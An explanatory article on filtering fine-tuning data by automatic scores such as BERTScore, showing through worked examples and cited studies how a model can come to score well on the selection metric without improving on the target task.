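# Selecting fine-tuning data by an automatic score, and whether models learn the score instead of the task

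## What is metric-based data selection, and what counts as gaming the metric?

Metric-based data selection uses an automatic score to decide which examples a language model trains on. A developer collects more examples than the training run needs, scores them with a program, and keeps the ones with high scores. The score, called the *selection metric*, is a *proxy*, meaning a measurable stand-in for a quality that is slow or expensive to measure directly, such as the accuracy of a translation. That quality is the *target*. Often the trained model gets better at the target. Sometimes it only gets better at writing text that scores well, which is called "gaming the metric", and sometimes the selection makes hardly any difference.

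### Fine-tuning, and why people filter the data

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on pairs of inputs (prompts) and outputs (completions), such as a question and its answer or a German sentence and its English translation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, describe it as ordinary next-word training on a new corpus. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Developers usually train the model to predict only the completion's tokens, not the prompt's, so the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training models with human feedback, calls the completions "what the model actually learns from". Training therefore pushes the model towards any pattern that recurs in the completions, good or bad.

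Writing good completions by hand takes a lot of work. For one multilingual collection that Jurafsky and Martin cite, 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 prompt–completion pairs. Developers increasingly have a language model write the pairs instead, which takes less work but produces many bad pairs, so they filter the results. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model wrote 31,777 question–answer pairs about German statutes. A second prompt was then used to check each pair against the statute, and 23,905 pairs (about 75%) were kept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual filters: removal of near-duplicates, removal of text that is very improbable under a reference model, format checks, and scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade texts). Without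 such filtering, models pick up the quirks of whichever model wrote their data.

Now take a developer who wants a model that restates a text faithfully, with the same facts in different words. The developer has a large pile of machine-written restatements and keeps those most similar to the original, which serves as the *reference*, the text against which the metric compares each candidate. Verbatim copies go in the bin first, since they would score highest of all and teach the model nothing about restating. BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by the similarity of the number vectors that represent them in context, is one possible metric for the job. Plain word overlap is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the original reads "The ferry to Aran was cancelled on Tuesday because the captain was ill", and there are two candidates:

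- "The Aran boat did not sail on Tuesday, as its captain was sick."
- "The ferry to Aran was cancelled on Thursday because the captain was ill."

The true restatement shares 6 of its 13 words with the original. The false one shares 12 of 13.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which filters paraphrases for training safety classifiers, makes a reasonable case for strict filtering, arguing that a false paraphrase in the data confuses the model, whereas discarding a good one only shrinks the dataset. Its judge found only about 6.5% of the truly equivalent sentence pairs, a trade-off the paper considers often worth making. The argument holds if the discarded paraphrases look much like the kept ones, but in the ferry example they don't. A filter based on word overlap removes the free rewordings first, so the smaller dataset has a higher proportion of near-copies, including some with the wrong day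 in them.

### Forms of selection

The simplest rule is to keep every pair that scores above a fixed threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts pre-training documents into instruction–answer pairs, has a small judge model grade each pair from 1 to 5, and keeps those with a 4 or a 5. In the ferry example, a threshold of ten shared words would admit the false restatement and reject the true one. Developers can check a threshold against human labels before using it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) did this for paraphrases, looking for the threshold with the best F1, which combines the share of accepted paraphrases that are good with the share of good paraphrases that the filter accepts. For SBERT, a similarity score computed from whole-sentence vectors, the choice of threshold made a clear difference, and the paper settled on 0.75. Changing the threshold made little difference for a BERT-based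 score and for the word-overlap score ROUGE-L, which suggests that those two scores hardly separated good paraphrases from bad ones.

Top-k selection fixes the size of the dataset rather than the minimum score. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used each of three quality estimation metrics to select the 80,000 best-scoring sentence pairs (0.8%) from a pool of 10 million, then trained translation models on them. These metrics score a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. The three training sets overlapped very little. Although all three metrics are supposed to measure translation quality, at this level of strictness the choice of metric almost entirely determines which examples the model sees.

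Best-of-n selection starts from prompts instead of finished pairs. The model writes n answers to each prompt, the metric ranks them, and the top one goes into the training set. With n = 2, the ferry prompt contributes the Thursday sentence. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, describes this method as one of the most widely used in preference training and one of the least documented. The name "best-of-n" also refers to having a deployed system sample several answers and return the best to the user, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

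Minimum Bayes risk selection, MBR for short, does without a reference. The other samples take its place, and the rule keeps the candidate that is on average most similar to them. In the notation of *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), with candidates $\mathcal{H}$, samples $\mathcal{Y}$ from the model and a similarity metric $f$, the choice is

$$\hat{h} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} f(h, y).$$

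If four of five similarly worded restatements correctly have the ferry cancelled on Tuesday and one has Thursday, the Thursday version gets the lowest average score and is not selected. An error that appeared in four of the five would be selected. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) trains translation models on the one selected translation for each source sentence, so the method needs no human translations.

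These rules all discard the answers they don't select, whereas a preference pair keeps one of them. The developer takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and trains the model towards the first and away from the second. This is commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) builds its pairs from the candidates with the highest and lowest MBR scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores a model's written-out chains of reasoning with a faithfulness metric and pairs the best with the worst. It then uses only the best chains for supervised fine-tuning and the full pairs for DPO. If the two ferry sentences were the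 only candidates, scoring by word overlap would produce a pair that trains the model towards the sentence with the wrong day and away from the correct restatement.

### Choosing answers, or choosing prompts as well

A rule can compare answers to the same prompt or prompt-answer pairs with different prompts. Lambert works through an example with five prompts, four answers each, and room for five training examples.

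| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept: best answer per prompt | Kept: five best pairs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Choosing the five highest-scoring pairs overall keeps two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. The average score of the kept examples rises from 0.76 to 0.78, partly because an awkward prompt has been dropped.

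Short, plain sentences are probably easier to restate closely than long ones full of clauses and figures, so a top-k rule over the whole pool would fill the training set with short, plain sentences. The restating model could then do badly on difficult texts even if every kept restatement were perfect. Choosing the best restatement of each text avoids that problem because every text stays in, but it can still teach the model a way of writing, such as staying as close as possible to the original wording. Best-of-n, MBR selection and preference pairs normally compare answers to one prompt. Thresholds and top-k selection usually run across a whole pool, so they can both change the mix of texts and teach a way of writing.

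### Goodhart's law

The general worry about relying on a proxy is called Goodhart's law, and it comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart (1997) recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968 and studying whether one could predict how much money people and firms would want to hold, which economists disagreed about at the time. His results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the money supply.

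Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for a narrower measure of money still held. Similar equations failed in most developed countries then, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure that the country's central bank had chosen as its indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart wrote that when a government tries to rely on a statistical regularity "for control purposes, that regularity will collapse".

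Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, applied Goodhart's law to training data. He filtered web documents with a classifier that scores how closely they resemble a collection of good ones. He argues that if enough documents are discarded based on this score, the ones left will have features that superficially resemble good text but may not be good.

The analogy is useful, but the failure comes about differently. In Goodhart's account, once the controls had gone, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, which inflated the measure the Bank was watching. A fine-tuned model has no such opportunity. The training file for the restating model contains texts and restatements but no scores. The score was used earlier to choose which restatements went into the file (or, with preference pairs, which of two ranked first), and the model then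 learns to imitate what it is given. Pombal and colleagues class data filtering as *indirect* interference because the metric affects the model's outputs only through the training data and the weights. "Gaming" here describes a result and doesn't imply that the model has a plan or knows that a metric exists.

### Measuring the result

To measure the effect of selection, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with a second model trained in the same way on an equally large random sample from the same pool. Comparing it with the model it started from is not enough, because fine-tuning on almost any reasonable restatements should improve both the similarity score and the faithfulness of a model that has never been trained to restate text. Pombal and colleagues trained a random-sample control on 80,000 pairs, and Gao kept every filtered dataset at 40 gigabytes so that the quantity of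 text could not explain the differences. The control should also match the form of selection. For example, Lambert suggests comparing "best answer per prompt" with "random answer per prompt", and "best pairs overall" with "random pairs overall".

Write $M$ for a model's result on the selection metric and $T$ for its result on the target, both on texts that neither model has trained on. The effects of the selection are then

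$$\Delta M = M_{\text{selected}} - M_{\text{random}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{selected}} - T_{\text{random}}.$$

Metric gaming is a positive $\Delta M$ without a matching $\Delta T$. It is clearest when $\Delta T is zero or negative. A small positive $\Delta T$ with a large $\Delta M$ is harder to judge, because it requires some idea of how much the target normally improves when the metric rises by that amount. $T$ has to come from human judgement or from an *evaluation metric*, a score used after training. If the evaluation metric is the same as the selection metric or closely related to it, the comparison is much less informative. Pombal and colleagues call this overlap *metric interference*.

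Four outcomes are of interest. The best is that scores rise on both the selection metric and other measures of quality. When Pombal and colleagues chose English–Chinese training pairs with the metric COMETKIWI, the model's COMETKIWI score was 72.99, compared with 67.79 when pairs were chosen at random, and the other eight metrics improved as well. All nine metrics are automatic, so we can only infer that the translations got better. But two of them, BLEU and chrF, just count overlapping words and characters, and are unlikely to have improved by accident.

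The same experiment contains a hint of the second outcome, in which the score rises but performance on the task does not. Training on pairs chosen with the metric xCOMET raised the model's xCOMET score from 69.47 to 74.75, while its score on another neural metric, BLEURT, fell from 59.71 to 59.05. Seven other measures improved, so this is far from proof of gaming. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, on a task close to that of the restating model. Their system reconstructs a text from the internal state that a language model forms while reading it. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and built preference pairs by score. One of their metrics, Anchor F1, measures the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original. Training on pairs chosen by Anchor F1 alone raised that score from 0.232 to 0.242. A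 second model's ability to answer questions from the reconstructions barely changed, at 0.249 against 0.254 for questions about the gist and 0.338 against 0.335 for details. These figures compare the model before and after preference training, with no random control, so they fit the pattern but don't strictly meet the definition.

Selection can also leave both numbers almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same system on only the winning reconstructions, chosen by a blend of gist, detail and Anchor F1. The gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.257, the detail score from 0.335 to 0.344, and Anchor F1 by 0.013. Selection of this kind does no harm, but it is close to a waste of computing time. The gains may have been small because the best of the eight samples were not very different from what the model already wrote.

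In the fourth outcome, the task improves while the score falls. This would happen if the kept examples taught the restating model to get the facts right in freer wording than the control model uses. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they chose pairs by the gist score alone. Gist rose to 0.363 and detail to 0.422, while Anchor F1, which measures overlap in names and numbers, dropped from 0.232 to 0.201. Anchor F1 was not the selection metric in that run, and the same judge model scored the pairs for selection and graded the answers, so the gains may be overstated. Still, a developer who looked only at Anchor F1 would have rejected the version that scored far better on the questions.

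## What does BERTScore reward, and which errors does it miss?

Word overlap gave the false ferry sentence a much higher score than the true one because it counts "ferry" and "boat" as different words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed a metric that counts such pairs as near-matches. A language model turns each word into numbers that reflect how people use the word, and the metric measures how close the numbers are. This works well for synonyms, but people also use "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in much the same way, so a sentence that gives the wrong day can still score high.

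### How the computation works

BERT is a language model trained to fill in words hidden from ordinary text. For each token in a sentence, it produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. These vectors are called *contextual embeddings* because they depend on the surrounding words, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. To compute BERTScore, a program runs the reference and the candidate through BERT or a related model and takes the vectors from an intermediate layer, where Zhang and colleagues found the best agreement with human ratings. For English, they recommend RoBERTa-large.

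The program then compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Each token takes its best match in the other text. The matching is greedy, so position doesn't matter and several tokens may share one match. Suppose the reference has $m$ tokens and the candidate has $n$, and write $S_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between the reference's token $i$ and the candidate's token $j$. Then

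$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} S_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} S_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall ($R$) averages over the reference's tokens and drops when the candidate leaves something out. Precision ($P$) averages over the candidate's tokens and drops when the candidate adds something. F1 combines the two, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

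Suppose the reference is the headline "ferry cancelled on Tuesday" and the candidate is "no Tuesday boat". The similarities in this table are invented, but they lie in the narrow, high range that RoBERTa-large tends to produce.

| Reference token | no | Tuesday | boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.84 | 0.85 | **0.95** |
| cancelled | **0.91** | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| on | 0.86 | **0.88** | 0.84 |
| Tuesday | 0.84 | **0.98** | 0.85 |

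The best matches in the four rows average 0.930, which is the recall. The best matches in the three columns (0.91, 0.98 and 0.95) average 0.947, which is the precision. F1 is 0.938.

Changing the day instead of the wording lowers BERTScore only slightly. If the reference is "ferry cancelled on Tuesday" and the candidate is "ferry cancelled on Thursday", three tokens match identical tokens at, say, 0.99 (a little under 1 because the surrounding words differ), and "Tuesday" matches "Thursday" at 0.95. Precision and recall are both 0.98. Adding a negation lowers the score about as little. In "ferry not cancelled on Tuesday", all four reference tokens still have identical matches, so recall is 0.99. The extra "not" lowers only the precision, to 0.968 if its best match is 0.88.

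| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry cancelled on Thursday (false) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.88 |
| ferry not cancelled on Tuesday (false) | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.88 |
| no Tuesday boat (true) | 0.947 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.64 |

The last column shows the scores after an optional rescaling, which makes them easier to read by spreading them out without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences, averaged their BERTScores to get a baseline $b$, and replaced each score $F$ with $(F-b)/(1-b)$, so that unrelated sentences score near 0. Their results for one German–English translation system, 0.9433 before rescaling and 0.6642 after, imply a $b$ of about 0.83, the value used in the table.

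The other optional step, rarity weighting, can change the order. It multiplies each token's best match by the token's inverse document frequency,

$$\operatorname{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{M_w}{M},$$

and divides by the sum of the weights. Here $M$ is the number of reference sentences and $M_w$ is the number of them that contain $w$, so "on" gets almost no weight and "Tuesday" gets more. This helps less than one might hope. Even if "Tuesday" carried half of the total weight and the other three tokens shared the rest equally, recall would be 0.97 for the Thursday headline and 0.947 for the true one. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests the weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes didn't, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

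BERTScore averages over tokens, so a single wrong token lowers the score less in a longer text. If one token in a text of $n$ tokens is wrong and its best match falls from 1 to $s$, precision and recall each fall by about $(1-s)/n$. With $s = 0.95$, a wrong day lowers each by about 0.004 in a sentence of 13 tokens and 0.0005 in a text of 100. The actual drop is a little larger because changing a word also shifts its neighbours' vectors. Free rewording changes most of the tokens, so it lowers the score by roughly the same amount however long the text is.

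### The case for the metric

BERTScore became popular because it matched human ratings better than competing metrics that count words. Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of individual German–English translations, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. BERTScore reached 0.550 and BLEU 0.415. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU wrongly scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

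A harder test used pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one with probability 0.685, compared with 0.527 for BLEU and 0.5 for random guessing. BERTScore therefore still got almost a third of the comparisons wrong. A classifier trained on pairs of this kind reached 0.831.

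Word-counting metrics can also penalise the wrong things. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) took human-written image captions and replaced either every "a", about one word in six, or an equal number of randomly chosen content words with a placeholder. Replacing "a" lowered BLEU more than replacing content words did, whereas BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.480 without "a" and to 0.413 without the content words. *COMPASS* (2026), which uses BERTScore to compare an LLM judge's outputs under two set-ups, justifies it on the usual grounds that it tolerates paraphrase and agrees better with human judgement.

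### Errors in familiar wording

BERTScore's ability to catch an error depends heavily on how the wrong text compares with the right one. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested this on a dataset that pairs each German sentence with a flawed machine translation, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. BERTScore passed if it scored the correct translation above the flawed one.

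When the reference was the independent translation, both candidates were worded differently from it, and BERTScore picked the correct one 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the error type. Hanna and Bojar then used the corrected version as the reference, so the flawed translation closely resembled it and the correct candidate was worded differently. Accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every error type except untranslated words, where it was 73%. BLEU's accuracy was under 13%. Some error types had only about 15 examples, but the common ones show the same drop. For wrong word choices, which had 171 examples, BERTScore's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 46.2%.

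This second arrangement is close to the restating developer's situation, where the original text is the reference and the choice is between a near-copy with an error and a correct restatement in other words.

In another of Hanna and Bojar's tests, which covered 11 kinds of grammatical difficulty, BERTScore ranked the good translation first in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. BERTScore did poorly on function words, the small grammatical words such as "or" and "to", where it was right in 42.9% of cases. It got every example of an ambiguous word right, probably because choosing the wrong sense puts an unrelated word in the sentence.

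Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, measured how much of BERTScore comes from shared words. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from four kinds of similarity between two sentences: meaning (as rated by people), sentence structure, word overlap and word forms. The variables were on the same scale, so the weights are comparable. Word overlap had a weight of 0.61 and meaning 0.27 on translations, and the weights were 0.67 and 0.12 on a general collection of sentence pairs. People's ratings of single sentences are noisy, which pulls the weight for meaning towards zero, so meaning may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because SBERT, which compares whole-sentence vectors, had weights of 0.14 for overlap and 0.73 for meaning on the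 same general collection.

Kaster and colleagues followed this up with 1,452 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase by a professional translator who had tried to change as much of the wording as possible, and a copy of the original with its nouns shuffled. For example, the shuffled copy of "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" contained the phrase "dive lobster". The metrics they examined, including BERTScore, clearly favoured the shuffled copies over the paraphrases. On 100 sets where the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original, the metrics on average slightly favoured the paraphrases. This fits the modest advantage Zhang and colleagues found on pairs of the same kind.

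BERTScore can also miss errors that replace a word with its opposite. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations that get the writer's sentiment wrong, explains that words like "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts and therefore have similar vectors. Among translations from Arabic and Spanish, those with a critical sentiment error scored on average only 8 BERTScore points below those without one. Nonsense translations scored far lower, so the metric did detect gross errors.

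In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report what looks like a more favourable result. They inserted one type of error at a time into human-written texts and checked whether the score fell as the damage increased. BERTScore passed most of these tests, including those for negated sentences and swapped names. But a metric passes if the score falls at all when a text is damaged, whereas a filter compares different texts with each other. BERTScore would pass this test on the Thursday headline, because it scores the headline below an exact copy, but a filter using BERTScore would still rank the headline above the true restatement.

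In some cases, an error doesn't lower the score at all. He and colleagues searched for errors of this kind by changing words one by one while keeping BERTScore as high as possible. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%. They found many such changes to numbers, dates, articles and pronouns. But when they turned these changes into general rules, the metric missed the resulting errors in only some of the sentences, so a wrong number usually lowers the score.

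### Missing text and typical text

BERTScore failed most clearly at detecting truncation. He et al. scored the original summaries of 100 news articles, each against ten other human-written summaries of the same article, and then cut more and more words off the end of the original summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough that F1 didn't drop. Their explanation is that summaries of the same article tend to begin alike and differ later on, so truncation removes the words that are hardest to match. In translation, where the two human versions of a sentence were nearly identical, truncation did lower the score.

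He et al. suggest reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. But submitting the entire article instead of a summary raised recall from 0.266 to 0.332, because a long text offers every reference token many possible matches. F1 does penalize this, falling from 0.223 to 0.065. A developer who filters summaries by recall alone would also need to check their length.

Typical phrasing also raises the score. Caglayan and colleagues scored human captions and a captioning system's output against other human captions of the same image or video. On the COCO image collection, the system averaged 0.61 and people averaged 0.55. On a video collection, the system averaged 0.60 and people 0.57. In Chinese–English translation, people scored slightly higher, with 0.69 against the system's 0.68.

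One likely reason is that people notice different things in a picture, whereas a trained system writes the most predictable caption, which matches everyone's fairly well. If so, the human captions lost points for being specific. In an extreme test, Caglayan and colleagues captioned all 5,000 COCO test images with the same sentence about a pizza on a table. It scored 0.373, compared with 0.628 for a strong captioning system. When they replaced every "woman" in a set of human captions with "man", the average BERTScore went from 0.551 to 0.549.

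### Scores near the ceiling

Because the baseline is about 0.83, all useful raw scores fall in the top sixth of the scale. A raw threshold of 0.90 corresponds to only 0.41 after rescaling, so a developer who doesn't know which version a program reports could easily set the wrong threshold. Scores also differ very little between good systems. Zhang and colleagues compared two English–French translation systems with BLEU scores of 40.8 and 43.2, a sizeable gap in that field, and found BERTScore recall of 0.8810 and 0.8869. A difference this small can be reliable when the scores are averaged over thousands of sentences, but a filter judges one example at a time, and a single reworded phrase could change an example's score by 0.006.

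BERTScore's advantage over word overlap may also disappear when all the texts come from the same model. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had three open models answer 100 prompts ten times each. They asked 2,976 people to rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt were. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.71 for BERTScore, 0.73 for the word-overlap score ROUGE, 0.74 for BLEU, and 0.75 for a score based on whole-sentence vectors. These correlations are too close to say much about which score is best, but BERTScore had no lead.

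BERTScore also did worse on more realistic material. Its correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the model, for questions about a short story, but only between 0.57 and 0.60 for prompts from real chatbot users, which drew longer answers. Hanna and Bojar had already suggested that BERTScore is better for comparing very different systems than for comparing several outputs of one system, as best-of-n selection always does.

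### What a high-BERTScore filter tends to keep

Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German–English translations by BERTScore and by human rating, and published some of the largest disagreements between the two rankings. Suppose a developer had kept the top quarter by BERTScore, or 140 translations.

| What the translation did | Human rank | BERTScore rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote "English" for "the German language" | 558 | 131 | kept |
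| Moved a border closure from Monday night to Tuesday night | 413 | 135 | kept |
| Said that most Republicans do see Trump's temperament, and that it is not a problem | 290 | 34 | kept |
| Wrote "several variables play a role" for "multiple variables at play" | 30 | 446 | dropped |
| Gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5 ft 11 in | 124 | 551 | dropped |

These examples are hand-picked extremes, so they show what kinds of mistakes a filter would make but not how often. The errors it would keep change a detail and leave the rest of the phrasing almost unchanged, while the translations it would drop express the same meaning in different words.

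A high threshold on F1 should also favour candidates of about the same length as the reference, because extra explanation lowers precision and omissions normally lower recall, though truncated summaries are an exception. Evidence from captions suggests that plain, predictable phrasing should score well too. These biases may not matter much if the pool is full of garbled or off-topic text, which BERTScore is good at removing. They matter more when a capable model wrote the pool and most of the remaining errors are small.

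In the restating task, after the developer removes verbatim copies, the top-scoring candidates are copies with a word or two changed, and the score doesn't reliably show whether the change was harmless. In the invented matrix, "boat" is as close to "ferry" as "Thursday" is to "Tuesday". If the original is "ferry cancelled on Tuesday", then "boat cancelled on Tuesday" and "ferry cancelled on Thursday" would both score 0.98, even though the second gives the wrong day.

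## How can a model come to optimise a score it never sees?

A filter that keeps texts with high BERTScores leaves a training file full of near-copies. A model that learns to imitate these texts will also write near-copies, so its outputs will score high even though it has never seen a score.

### Filtering changes the distribution, and training copies it

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ to some prompt before filtering. Suppose a filter keeps every answer with a score $s(y)$ of at least $c$, and let $a$ be the acceptance rate, the share of candidates that pass. The kept answers then follow the distribution

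$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/a & \text{if } s(y) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filtered data follow the model's original distribution conditioned on passing the filter. Suppose 40% of a model's restatements are near-copies and 60% are free rewordings, and the filter passes 30% of the near-copies but only 5% of the rewordings. Out of 100 candidates, it keeps 12 near-copies and 3 rewordings, so near-copies rise from 40% of the candidates to 80% of the filtered data.

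Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability that the model, written $\pi$, gives to the kept answers. That average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi(y)] = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the kept answers are, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches $q$ and writes near-copies 80% of the time. A model that matched $q$ exactly would pass the filter every time, and real training runs move towards that without reaching it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses the same decomposition for a more general case, in which the score sets how much each example counts.

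Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the link to optimisation exact. The probability that the model's answer passes is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all passing answers, and differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

$$\nabla \log \Pr(\text{pass}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average fine-tuning update on the kept answers. The left-hand side is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of passing. An ordinary imitation step on filtered data therefore also optimises the model to pass the filter. The equality holds while the candidates come from the model being trained. If the developer instead filters a file once at the start, the equality holds for the first step and is approximate afterwards. Qin and Springenberg (2025) state this conclusion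 in their title, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for image generators. Users pick one of $K$ generated images, preferring those with a higher "reward", and the next generator trains on the picks. The expected reward (strictly, the expected exponential of the reward) rises at each round, although the generator has no access to the reward. The size of the increase depends on how much the reward varies among the candidates, and it is small when they are all about equally good.

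Selection can only reweight answers that are already in the pool. A threshold that keeps a fraction $a$ of the answers makes each one it keeps $1/a$ times as frequent as before, and best-of-n selection makes an answer at most $n$ times as frequent. If one candidate in a thousand contains a trick that raises the score without improving the answer, the trick can appear in at most 1% of the examples after a top-10% filter, and in at most 0.8% after best-of-8. One round of selection therefore mostly reinforces habits that were already common.

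### How far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence between the selected and the original distribution is the average, over selected answers, of $\log(q/p)$. With a threshold, that ratio is $1/a$ for every kept answer, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{a}.$$

Keeping the top 10% gives $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The filter on German statute questions kept about 75% of its pairs, which gives 0.29 nats. Pombal and colleagues kept 0.8% of their sentence pairs, which gives 4.83 nats.

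For best-of-n, rank the possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of $n$ falls at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, and so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 8$ this is 1.20 nats. Keeping only the top eighth of all answers would give 2.08 nats. Best-of-8 moves the distribution less because about a third of the time none of the eight samples is in the top eighth, so it selects a lower-scoring answer.

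This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, but language models sometimes give the same answer more than once. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence can never exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This is normally true of long answers but may not be true of a four-word headline, where several of the eight samples could be identical.

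KL divergence is a rough measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using it to compare different training methods, because changes unrelated to the score also increase the divergence, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. If people or another model wrote the pool, $p$ describes the pool rather than the model before training, and the divergence measures how different the selected data are from what a random-sample control would imitate.

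### Splitting the score into target and error

Write each example's score as $s = t + e$, where $t$ is its quality on the target and $e$ is the metric's error. High-scoring examples tend to have a high $t$ and also a high $e$, since both help them past the threshold. If $t$ and $e$ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), the expected target value of an example with score $s$ is

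$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[t] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

Gao and colleagues derive this formula and interpret it to mean that selection increases quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is noise. The table applies the formula to several filters and gives the gains in standard deviations of the target.

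| Selection rule | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain in score | Average gain in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 75% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Top 50% | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Best of 8 | at most 1.20 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 0.8% | 4.83 | 3.87 | 1.94 |

In every row, the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but the target still improves. A stricter filter always gives better examples, so under these assumptions it would make sense to filter as strictly as the size of the pool allows. A less accurate metric would make the target's gain smaller but wouldn't reverse it. If the error's standard deviation were twice the target's, a fifth of the gain in score would be improvement in the target.

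### Errors the model can learn

The table shows gains in the kept examples. The trained model writes new answers to new prompts, and whether the error carries over to those answers depends on whether it follows a pattern the model can learn.

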